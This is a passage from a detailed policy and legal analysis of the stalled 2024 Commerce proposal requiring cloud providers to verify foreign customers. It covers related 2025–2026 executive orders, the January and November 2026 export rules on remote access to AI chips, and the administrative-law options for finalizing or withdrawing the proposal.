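The deletion of section 5 has little to do with cloud customers, although it looks like a rejection of identity checks. Biden had wanted benefits programs to accept digital documents such as mobile driver's licenses, and had asked agencies to consider services that would confirm an applicant's details with a yes or no. Banks could have used those services too, but cloud companies were not among the listed users. The deletion did, however, end a requirement for practical federal guidance on verifying people remotely with digital documents, which a cloud provider could have used in designing a CIP.

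The change to the sanctions is more relevant. Biden's wording allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of anyone who provided goods or services in support of certain cyberattacks, including, in principle, an American company that rented out the servers. Trump's amendment protects American providers from that sanction but leaves foreign resellers exposed to it. The Treasury can therefore already sanction a foreign reseller that supports attackers, and American providers would then generally have to stop dealing with it. But the Treasury first has to know who the reseller is and what it did, which would often require the kind of records that the identity rule was supposed to create.

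Trump left Executive Order 13984 unchanged. His June order, Executive Order 14306, lists it among the orders that had amended Obama's, and he could have revoked it there with one more sentence. His staff were changing single words in related orders, so they can hardly have forgotten it. This is somewhat better evidence that he chose to keep the cloud order than the yearly renewals of the cyber emergency are. It is still modest, because Executive Order 14306 amended two other orders, and leaving a third as it was required no decision about the cloud rule.

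According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), earlier administrations tried to consolidate responsibility for cybersecurity in the federal government, while Executive Order 14306 attempted to pass these responsibilities to industry or remove them. A rule requiring cloud companies to check their own customers would fit the aim of shifting responsibility to industry, but the inspections, annual certifications and penalties that Commerce attached to it would not.

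### Cyber and AI policy in 2026

Biden's cybersecurity strategy made implementing Executive Order 13984 a priority. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026, does not mention the order or checks on cloud customers. This omission means less than it would in a detailed plan, because the document is short and makes few specific commitments, and the administration left the details to later "policy vehicles".

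The administration's general approach to regulation is clearer. It promised to reduce compliance costs and wrote that cyber defense should not become "a costly checklist". It also promised to remove "burdensome, ineffective regulations". Microsoft had used very similar words about the data collection requirements in the 2024 proposal, though this is probably a coincidence because the phrase is common in Washington. An official who took the promise seriously would still find it hard to defend the proposal as Commerce wrote it.

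The administration also promised to "uproot criminal infrastructure" and to give companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Rented servers are part of that infrastructure, so these measures have the same target as the cloud rule. However, disruption begins after someone has found an attacker, while identity checks begin when a customer opens an account. The Congressional Research Service found in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrored earlier government policy, but the strategy does not include the cloud rule.

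On the day the strategy came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14390 on cybercrime and fraud. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to review the "operational, technical, diplomatic, and regulatory frameworks" for fighting foreign criminal organizations. They had until 4 July to send the President an action plan, which had to cover tracking and disrupting attackers' "enabling infrastructure".

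That review was a natural opportunity to revive the cloud rule, since investigators tracing a scam need to know who rented the servers. But Trump assigned it to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security and to the Attorney General, not to the Commerce Secretary, who holds the powers under Executive Order 13984. The named officials could still have recommended finishing the rule, and the order did not require them to publish their plan. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for the higher education technology association's members, concluded that neither the strategy nor the order imposed new regulatory obligations on them.

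Three months later, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), to address AI models that could help attackers. The order requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

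The training report was also meant to address dangerous cyber capabilities, but this arrangement is a poor substitute for it. A foreign developer who planned to use a model for attacks would not volunteer it for testing, whereas the cloud company would have filed the training report whether or not the developer cooperated. The new measurements might help Commerce define which models are reportable, something it did not do in 2024. But a cloud provider could not apply a classified standard, and it would need to judge the model before or during training, when there is no finished model to measure.

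Trump also stated that the order's section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for new AI models. This does not rule out a training report, since the 2024 draft would have let customers continue training without permission. But it shows that the administration was wary of compulsory measures, even for models it considered a security risk. The order's main compulsory measure against attackers is criminal prosecution. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including cases under the identity fraud statute.

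Later statements followed the same approach. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on a directive that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and instructs agencies to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries. Guarding a data center could include vetting the people who rent its computers, but an instruction to agencies does not by itself require cloud companies to do this. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House announced a 29 September order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

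### Abandoned or held in reserve

The vice president was speaking about AI companies in general, not about the cloud rule. It is unclear whether any Commerce official has explained, in public or in testimony to Congress, what the department plans to do with the 2024 proposal. If none has, there are two main ways to read the administration's silence.

One possibility is that the Trump administration has quietly abandoned the rule. It has promised lighter regulation, relied on voluntary arrangements with AI developers, and passed up several good opportunities to mention cloud customers. Commerce can also abandon a proposal by leaving it unfinished, without having to defend the decision. But the omissions may not signal abandonment, because Biden also passed up a good opportunity to mention cloud customers in Executive Order 14144, when his Commerce Department still planned to issue a final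 rule.

The other reading is that the administration is keeping Executive Order 13984 as a cybersecurity power for later use. Trump signed the order, left it in place when his staff amended related orders, and has kept in force the national emergency it relies on. His support for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA shows that he could accept a rule like this one if he thought the danger was serious enough.

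But the order would be slow to use in a crisis, because the government cannot impose special measures until 180 days after it issues the final identity rules. An administration that wanted to be able to block foreign attackers' accounts quickly would have good reason to finish those rules now. Alternatively, Trump could use the existing emergency to sign a new order without the waiting period, and would then not need to keep the old one in reserve.

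Officials are therefore more likely to have abandoned the rule than to be holding the order in reserve with a plan to use it. Abandonment is the better explanation for the training report, since Trump revoked the order behind it, Executive Order 14110, and his White House called that order the start of an onerous regime. For the identity checks, it is just as likely that no senior official has made a decision.

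A withdrawal notice would show that Commerce had abandoned the rule, while an entry among the Unified Agenda's long-term actions would suggest that Commerce was holding it in reserve. Commerce's budget requests could also help, because they are supposed to include the cost of carrying out Executive Order 13984. A request for staff to inspect CIPs would be strong evidence that Commerce had not given up on the rule, as would a new cost estimate or a recommendation for cloud identity checks in the action plan on cybercrime. A member of Congress could also ask the Commerce Secretary about the rule's status.

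## The 2026 export rules on remote access to AI chips

In 2026 Commerce left the cloud rule unfinished but used export controls to address a related problem. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American AI chips can get remote access to them by renting them over a network from someone else's data center. In January Commerce made customer checks a condition for some licenses to sell chips to China. In November it began requiring licenses for chips that go to data centers serving large Chinese customers. Neither rule deals with attackers who rent ordinary servers under false names, the main concern of Executive Order 13984.

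### Customer checks in the January rule

Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to China, and until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny applications. On 15 January, the final rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026) changed this for some chips. BIS now decides case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other chips below set limits to users in China and Macau. One limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. The export rules measure computing power by TPP, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

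To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must make several certifications. Some protect American buyers, such as one that exports will not exceed half the computing power sold to customers in the United States. Others concern the people who will use the chips and resemble parts of the 2024 proposal.

The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and submit it to the bureau. The procedures must prevent remote use by military and military-intelligence users, weapons programs and companies on the bureau's trade blacklist. If the recipient rents the chips out as IaaS, the exporter must also list any intended remote users that are located in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or that have their headquarters or their ultimate parent company's headquarters there. The exporter must verify that the recipient will not, without the bureau's permission,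 pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application.

The Trump administration has already required customer checks for cloud services, but only in a narrow setting. The requirement applies to foreign companies that want American chips, and they can avoid it by going without the chips. The 2024 proposal would have applied to American providers regardless of the hardware they rented out. It also specified the data to collect from each foreign customer, whereas the January rule calls for "rigorous" procedures without defining them.

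The list of remote users could be the hardest condition to meet. Almost every customer of a public cloud in Shanghai is in China, so the exporter would have to name nearly all the intended customers when it applied. That might work for a data center with three large tenants, but not for one that opens accounts every day. The bureau plans to check the certifications routinely, which will be much harder in Shanghai than in the United States. The bureau expects the new policy to add only about 100 license applications a year.

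The bureau exempted the January rule from Trump's ten-for-one order, saying "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security". The exemption is slightly odd here, because the rule loosened a restriction. But if the bureau applies the exemption this readily, the order would probably do little to hinder a final cloud rule.

### The gap that remained

The bureau sent its next draft chip rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation," to the White House in February and withdrew it in March. It is unclear whether the draft dealt with remote access.

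On 31 May the bureau issued guidance on Chinese companies' operations abroad. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance confirmed that a license requirement from November 2023 still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This group covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Some exporters had been unsure whether the requirement still applied because the bureau was no longer enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of where such a subsidiary would still need a license.

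The 2023 requirement depends on who receives the chips. A Chinese company can't get them for its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but it could rent them from a Malaysian-owned data center, because the recipient would then be Malaysian.

The bureau had helped create this gap. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau concluded that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed this view in 2014. A data center could therefore rent computing power to customers in countries where it could not have shipped the chips.

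### Who needs a license under the November rule

BIS (2026) announced the new rule in a press release dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The bureau said it aimed to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "data centers in third countries". The interim final rule took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

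The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the section can require a license to export advanced chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. A license is needed if the person doing so knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The section also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology.

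Computing power counts as significant above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is a small number of chips by the standards of frontier AI. 760 H200s can perform at most about 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI training. At full speed they would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the default threshold for training reports in Biden's AI order.

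The new threshold is also easier to apply than the one Biden set, because a provider knows how many chips it has rented to a customer. A chip count is close to the kind of test the US Chamber of Commerce requested in 2024.

An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing power across several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. It is less clear whether the operator must also add up the computing power of different customers. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for "companies" from the listed places, while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity". Ten Chinese startups with 80 H200s each would put a data center over the limit if the bureau counts them together, but none would come close if it counts them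 separately.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data center might buy chips to serve local banks, then rent them to a Chinese AI company two years later. If that takes the data center over the threshold, the change of use requires a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. A reseller also cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign-made products with a small share of American content if it knows the chips inside will serve a prohibited use.

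Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". The rules exempt recommendation systems, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as those of online shops and social media companies. A Chinese retailer could therefore keep renting chips abroad to suggest products to its shoppers.

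Finally, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. Commerce considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption does not appear to extend to § 744.24, so an American cloud company would still need to watch how much computing power it rents to Chinese customers from a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

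### What a data center has to find out

The November rule is a licensing requirement and does not set up anything like a CIP, but whether a license is needed depends on facts about the customers. The operator needs to know where a large customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is, how many chips it uses across linked sites, and whether the recommendation exception applies. The supplier needs to get this information from the operator before shipping. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators and cloud providers to review their customer due diligence, and suggests that companies with many sites consider separating computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

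The rule requires a license only where a party has "knowledge". As with the training reports in the 2024 proposal, a company can't escape its duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. For example, if an operator's biggest tenant is a six-month-old Singapore company that has no website and rents 2,000 chips, the operator would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to ask who was behind the company.

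Still, this information is much narrower than what a CIP would have collected. The operator does not need a customer's email address or the internet addresses from which it logs in, and it can ignore small customers unless the bureau adds them together. Commerce proposed in 2024 to identify the people who owned at least 25 percent of a customer, whereas the November test depends on where companies are located. It covers a Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou, but not an independent company founded in Singapore by a Chinese citizen.

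A Chinese AI company could evade this rule too, by using a shell company to hide its headquarters. The rule applies to computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, which seems to include renting through a middleman, but the operator has to discover the arrangement first. The threshold helps, because a shell company renting 800 expensive chips attracts more attention than one renting a single server.

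### The legal basis and data centers in the United States

The export rules rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes Commerce to control exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The bureau cited the act as its authority for the January rule, and it amended the same regulations in November. Commerce therefore did not need Executive Order 13984, or a replacement for Biden's AI order, to issue either rule. The act also exempts such rules from the usual requirement to seek comments before they take effect. The November rule has its own regulation identifier number, 0694-AK50, so it is separate from the cloud proposal.

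This legal basis also limits the rule, because the license requirement applies only if someone ships or transfers a chip or changes its use. The bureau regulated the chips instead of the rental because its old position was that renting out computing power is not an export. Wiley Rein finds that the November rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

The deadline for existing data centers fits this approach poorly. An operator that received its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer for a year is not exporting anything, yet it must get a license to continue. An operator that continues without one risks future restrictions rather than a penalty for the rental itself, perhaps because the drafters saw this problem. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments that gave Chinese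 companies remote access. An operator that lost its supply of chips over such a deployment would have reason to contest those assertions.

Data centers in the United States are probably outside § 744.24. An American company that sells chips to a data center in Virginia is not exporting them, and a transfer under the export regulations takes place within a foreign country. The bureau's press release refers to third countries. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule would increase scrutiny of sales to data centers abroad.

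The section may affect American data centers, because it applies worldwide and the deadline for existing data centers, as Morrison Foerster describes it, contains no exception for American ones. Chinese customers' use of an American site could also affect whether a company needs a license to send chips abroad. Suppose a cloud company runs data centers in Virginia and Johor as one system, and Chinese customers use 600 H200s in Virginia and 300 in Johor. If the bureau counts both, the company is over the threshold and needs a license to send more chips to Johor. It could avoid needing the license by serving all its Chinese customers from Virginia, so this is a good subject for a public comment.

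On the more likely reading, a Chinese company can still rent a thousand chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license. The November rule gives it a reason to rent there by making it harder to rent chips in Malaysia. American investigators can at least subpoena a provider in Virginia, but only if they already have some reason to ask about the customer.

### Reactions and the bill in Congress

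Early reactions focused on who wrote the November rule. The bureau announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau may have wanted to distance itself from the rule or to give credit. Companies with questions about how to count customers or link data centers will be asking an office that did not draft the text.

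The law firms were more concerned with its breadth. Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had generally expected only some of the changes, and that the others would have major implications for many kinds of company. It singled out the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as subjects for comment. Its clients include the companies that would have to comply, so it has reason to stress the difficulties. Foreign governments may object as well, because Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to Stan, the possible responses include import restrictions and new license requirements.

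Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act. The department could then regulate a foreign company's use of chips in Virginia without having to find that a chip was exported or transferred. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by a company that installs AI hardware. By March 2026 the bill looked serious enough that a large law firm, Latham & Watkins, published advice for exporters, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

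It is unclear whether the Senate has acted on the bill. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The November rule could weaken their case, since Commerce has now dealt with the best-known part of the problem without new powers. But the rule's awkward treatment of existing data centers could strengthen their case by showing what Commerce can't easily do under the present law. The bill would not replace the cloud rule, because it would give Commerce a power over controlled technology, and most rented servers contain nothing that an exporter would need a license to ship.

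### Three customers under both rules

The table compares the 2024 proposal, had Commerce made it final, with the November 2026 rule.

| Customer | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-headquartered company renting 1,000 H200 chips in Malaysia | Identity check and possible training report, but only if the seller is an American provider or its reseller | License required |
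| A criminal renting one ordinary US server under a false name | Identity check, unless the criminal passes as American | No requirement |
| A Norwegian company training a large model on a US cloud | Identity check, and a training report if the model meets the technical conditions | No requirement |

The Chinese company's chips add up to about 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold. If the Malaysian data center orders new chips to serve the company, the exporter needs a license both because of the customer and because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the data center already owns the chips and signs the contract in December 2026, the data center needs a license for the change of use. The government can refuse the license in either case, which it could not have done under the training report. With 500 chips, or about 7.9 million TPP, the company would fall below the threshold, unless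 the data center had other Chinese customers and the bureau counted them together.

The 2024 proposal would not have covered this customer if the Malaysian data center had bought its own chips and had no connection to an American cloud company. If the data center was reselling an American provider's capacity, it would have had to identify the Chinese company and report a training run that met the technical conditions. For large Chinese customers abroad, the export rule is therefore stronger than the proposal, and it covers data centers that the proposal did not.

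The criminal wants a cheap server in Ohio to send phishing emails, and signs up as "John Miller" with a stolen card. The November rule would not apply, even if the criminal worked for a company in Beijing, because an ordinary server has no controlled AI chip, nobody is exporting anything, and the computing power is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

Under the proposal, the provider would at least have had to decide whether "John Miller" was a US person. If he claimed an address in Ohio and the provider believed him, he would have escaped verification. If the provider treated him as foreign, it would have had to verify his identity and keep records that investigators could later request. A capable criminal might still have got through. But Trump had this kind of customer in mind when he signed Executive Order 13984, and no part of the 2026 export rules affects such customers.

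The Norwegian company rents 20,000 advanced chips in Texas for a model that turns out to be good at finding software vulnerabilities. The November rule does not apply, whatever the size of the run, for two separate reasons. Neither the company nor its parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, and the chips never leave Texas. Under the proposal, the provider would have identified the company and, if the model met the conditions, reported the run to Commerce.

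The government loses more without the report when the customer is an obscure company whose backers are hard to identify. A well-known Norwegian company might announce the model itself, and an allied government could ask about it. If the obscure company's true parent were in China, the November rule would require a license to rent it chips located in Norway, but probably not the same chips in Texas.

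## What Commerce would have to do to finalize or withdraw the proposal

Unless Commerce has already withdrawn the 2024 proposal, it could still finalize it to deal with attackers who rent ordinary American servers. Finalizing it would be harder now than in 2024, because Trump has revoked one of the two executive orders behind it and the public comments are more than two years old. To withdraw the proposal, Commerce would only need to publish a short notice.

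### How a proposal ends

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on federal rulemaking, sets no deadline for finalizing a proposed rule. Congress has set deadlines for some programs, such as Medicare, whose regulations must normally become final within three years of being proposed. IEEPA has no such deadline, so the cloud proposal does not expire.

The APA has no procedure for withdrawing a proposal. According to *Going Through Regulatory Withdrawal*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, agencies customarily publish a withdrawal notice in the Federal Register and must then start over if they still want a rule. Under old instructions from the Office of the Federal Register, an agency cannot withdraw a document already published there by letter alone.

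A withdrawal notice can be brief. In September 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) used a single notice to withdraw 16 proposals and similar documents, along with 38 other planned actions. It cited the government's deregulatory initiative and the department's changing needs and priorities. Commerce could give the same reasons. It could also propose a rule again later, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noted it could do with some proposals it withdrew in 2018 (CRE's *EPA Withdraws Several Proposed Rules* (2018)).

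An entry marked "withdrawn" in the Unified Agenda is probably not enough to withdraw a proposed rule. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a rule on drug rebates in February 2019. That July the White House announced that President Trump had decided to withdraw it, and the agenda listed it as withdrawn, but the department never published a withdrawal notice. A year later Trump ordered the department to finish the rule. Notice & Comment argued that the earlier public statements had already withdrawn it, but the department issued a final version in November 2020 without proposing it again. A "withdrawn" entry for the cloud rule would be good evidence of Commerce's intentions, but Commerce could still argue that the proposal was pending.

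On 30 May 2025, the Federal Highway Administration withdrew a proposal published three weeks after the cloud proposal and said it would also remove the rule from the agenda, treating these as separate steps (*Highway Safety Improvement Program; Withdrawal*, 2025).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce had more trouble getting rid of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was already in effect. The Biden administration had issued it in January 2025, with a compliance date of 15 May for most provisions. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. But *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that an agency generally has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one, and Commerce had not done so.

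Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, agencies must send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then use a fast-track procedure to overturn it.

GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO's general counsel concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review under that law, but that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule. That decision applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered and in practice suspended their licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion, but it had also told GAO that non-enforcement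 would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which weakened this argument.

After the decision, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that no valid action exempted companies from it. The practical consequences were smaller than this suggests, because GAO can't make an agency enforce a rule and the Congressional Review Act "bars judicial review", as the Department of Transportation (2025) noted in a memo. It is unclear whether Commerce ever sent the announcement to Congress.

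BIS had meanwhile struggled to write a replacement. The draft it withdrew in March 2026 would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in the November rule on remote access, 18 months after announcing that it would. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the repeal removed the limits on computing power for different countries and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster describes the same rule as restoring earlier license requirements. The BIS press release does not mention the repeal.

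Commerce needs none of these steps to abandon the cloud proposal, because no company has duties under it that Commerce would have to suspend. GAO contrasted the non-enforcement policy with interim steps such as a proposed rule. In 2024, GAO had decided that draft guidance from another part of Commerce was not a rule, because the agency was still asking for comments and the draft did not change anyone's obligations. The same reasoning would apply to the cloud proposal. Commerce probably would not have to report to Congress even if it announced that it would never finish the rule.

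### Could anyone force a decision?

An outsider who sued to make Commerce finish the rule would have little chance of winning. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. Executive Order 13984 requires only a proposal and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. IEEPA does not require the President to use the powers it grants. In *TRAC v. FCC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out factors for judging whether an agency's delay is unreasonable, but a plaintiff would first have to show that Commerce had a duty to act.

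The APA also gives people the right to petition an agency to issue or repeal a rule. A company attacked from rented servers could ask Commerce to finish the rule and sue if Commerce refused. But in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court described its review of such refusals as extremely limited and highly deferential. The plaintiffs won that case, but they had a statute that told the agency how to decide, which the company would not have.

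Cloud companies that want the proposal withdrawn, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition requested in 2024, can't force that either, because a proposal is not a final action that a court can review. A published withdrawal is reviewable, and in *United Mine Workers v. Department of Labor* (2004), the D.C. Circuit sent a withdrawn proposal on air quality in mines back to the agency because the agency had not adequately explained the withdrawal. Commerce would have a stronger defense because it has no statutory duty to regulate cloud customers, but leaving the proposal pending carries even less legal risk.

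### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

A final rule would need a sound basis in IEEPA, and affected companies could challenge it in court. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. The government had relied on his power to "regulate" imports. The majority replied that regulating does not normally include taxing, and that none of the nine verbs in the relevant clause, which include "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", allows the President to raise revenue.

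This reasoning does little to undermine the cloud rule, which would not raise revenue. Some of it helps Commerce. The majority accepted a broad ordinary meaning of "regulate", including to control or to direct by rule. It also described the nine verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a description that fits an American provider renting servers to a Brazilian company. But the justices did not decide how far the power to regulate extends.

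Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to claim powers of great economic or political importance. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The doctrine would also be hard to apply to the cloud rule. Roberts mentioned a case about $430 billion in student debt, whereas Commerce's high estimate of the cloud rule's cost was $171.7 million a year. A challenger could argue that this estimate was far too low and that requiring customer checks across an industry is a new use of IEEPA, but the rule would still be much smaller than the student debt program.

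The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's objection that providers would have to question Americans as well as foreigners is more serious. The coalition cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case from the Iranian hostage crisis in which the Supreme Court refused to extend IEEPA to transactions that did not themselves involve foreign property. The justices still upheld the President's action, partly because Congress seemed to accept broad executive power in such matters. Commerce would struggle to use that argument now, because the 2026 majority called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow". Commerce also can't expect judges to defer to its reading of an unclear statute, since the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

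Commerce could reduce this risk by asking Americans only for a signed statement that they are US persons. It could then reasonably argue that this requirement is a necessary part of regulating sales to foreigners.

The coalition also argued that the cost of identity checks would indirectly regulate the flow of information across borders, which IEEPA forbids. In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), a federal judge in Washington blocked Commerce from using IEEPA to stop American companies from hosting and delivering TikTok's content, holding that this probably violated that prohibition. An identity check is much milder, because a customer who passes it can continue to publish. A special measure that cut off every customer in a country would be much closer to the TikTok ban, so the special measures are more vulnerable to this argument than the identity checks.

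### What Commerce could change without new comments

An agency may change a rule in response to comments, but the final version must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court asked whether the change was reasonably foreseeable and found that it was, because the Labor Department might drop part of a proposal after considering it. The D.C. Circuit rejected a "surprise switcheroo" in *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005), after EPA proposed one reading of its rules and then adopted the opposite one.

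The D.C. Circuit held in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983) that notice must come from the agency itself, so a commenter's suggestion of a change does not count as notice. The table applies these cases to the changes Commerce would be most likely to consider.

| Change to the 2024 draft | Possible without new comments? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the training report | Yes | An agency that proposes a duty may decide against it. |
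| Excluding proxies and content delivery networks | Probably | Commerce discussed both by name, and the coalition argued that they do not fit the definition. |
| Accepting customers' own statements that they are American | Probably | The draft left providers to choose how to distinguish US persons from others. |
| Keeping foreign resellers' CIPs under Executive Order 13984 | Doubtful | The duty would be the same, but Commerce had attributed it to the revoked order. |
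| Exempting providers with abuse-deterrence programs by default | Doubtful | Commerce proposed to decide on each application, and the idea of a default came from commenters. |
| Requiring national identification numbers | Probably not | Commerce had proposed to leave them out. |
| Setting a numerical threshold for training reports | No | The draft contained no number to comment on. |

### Finishing the identity rule on the 2024 record

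Commerce's fastest option is to issue only the cybersecurity provisions, using the comments it already has. It would delete the training report, the AI definitions and the related parts of the certifications. That would also remove most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Commerce would then have to decide what to do about resellers. The safest choice legally would be to require identity checks on resellers but not on their customers, though this would leave a gap for attackers.

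In the final notice, Commerce would have to answer the significant comments, including those about cost. It would also have to resolve the coalition's complaint that it counted proxies and content delivery networks as IaaS, although customers generally can't run their own software on them. The fix must be in the regulation itself, not in another agency document, because providers need to know from the regulation whether they are covered.

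After White House review, Commerce would publish the rule and send it to Congress and GAO. If the White House classified it as major, the rule normally could not take effect for at least 60 days, instead of the usual 30.

The age of the comments is the main weakness of this route. Courts have not set an age at which a record becomes too old. The D.C. Circuit has dealt with the problem mainly when agencies reissued rules that courts had struck down. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. CAB* (1983), it suggested that an agency might not need new comments if the record was still fresh. In *Mobil Oil v. EPA* (1994), it decided that the agency did need them. Commerce is better off in one respect because no court has struck down the cloud rule. But its cost figures date from January 2024 or earlier, and commenters were responding to a different package under two presidential orders.

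Commerce also lacks evidence that identity checks work. As the coalition pointed out, the White House advisory panel that studied the abuse of American servers reported that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies comparing ways to tell domestic abusers from foreign ones. Commerce can't fill that gap from the existing comments. It may not have to, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct their own studies. A reasonable prediction can be enough. Commerce would do better to predict that records will help investigators than to predict that checks will keep skilled attackers out.

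Finally, Commerce would have to explain its new legal basis. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. This is fairly easy here because the proposal never took effect and few companies can have relied on it. However, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts uphold a rule only on the grounds the agency gave when issuing it. If Commerce kept the reseller checks, it would need to explain in the final notice why Executive Order 13984 supports them, because government lawyers could not supply that explanation later in court.

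### Issuing a supplemental notice

Commerce could instead publish a supplemental notice, which reopens an existing proposal for comments on specific changes. Commerce would keep the 2024 comments and docket but ask for current cost figures, evidence about identity checks and views on the new legal basis. It could also request comment on alternative approaches to resellers and exemptions, which would make its final choice easier to defend as a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

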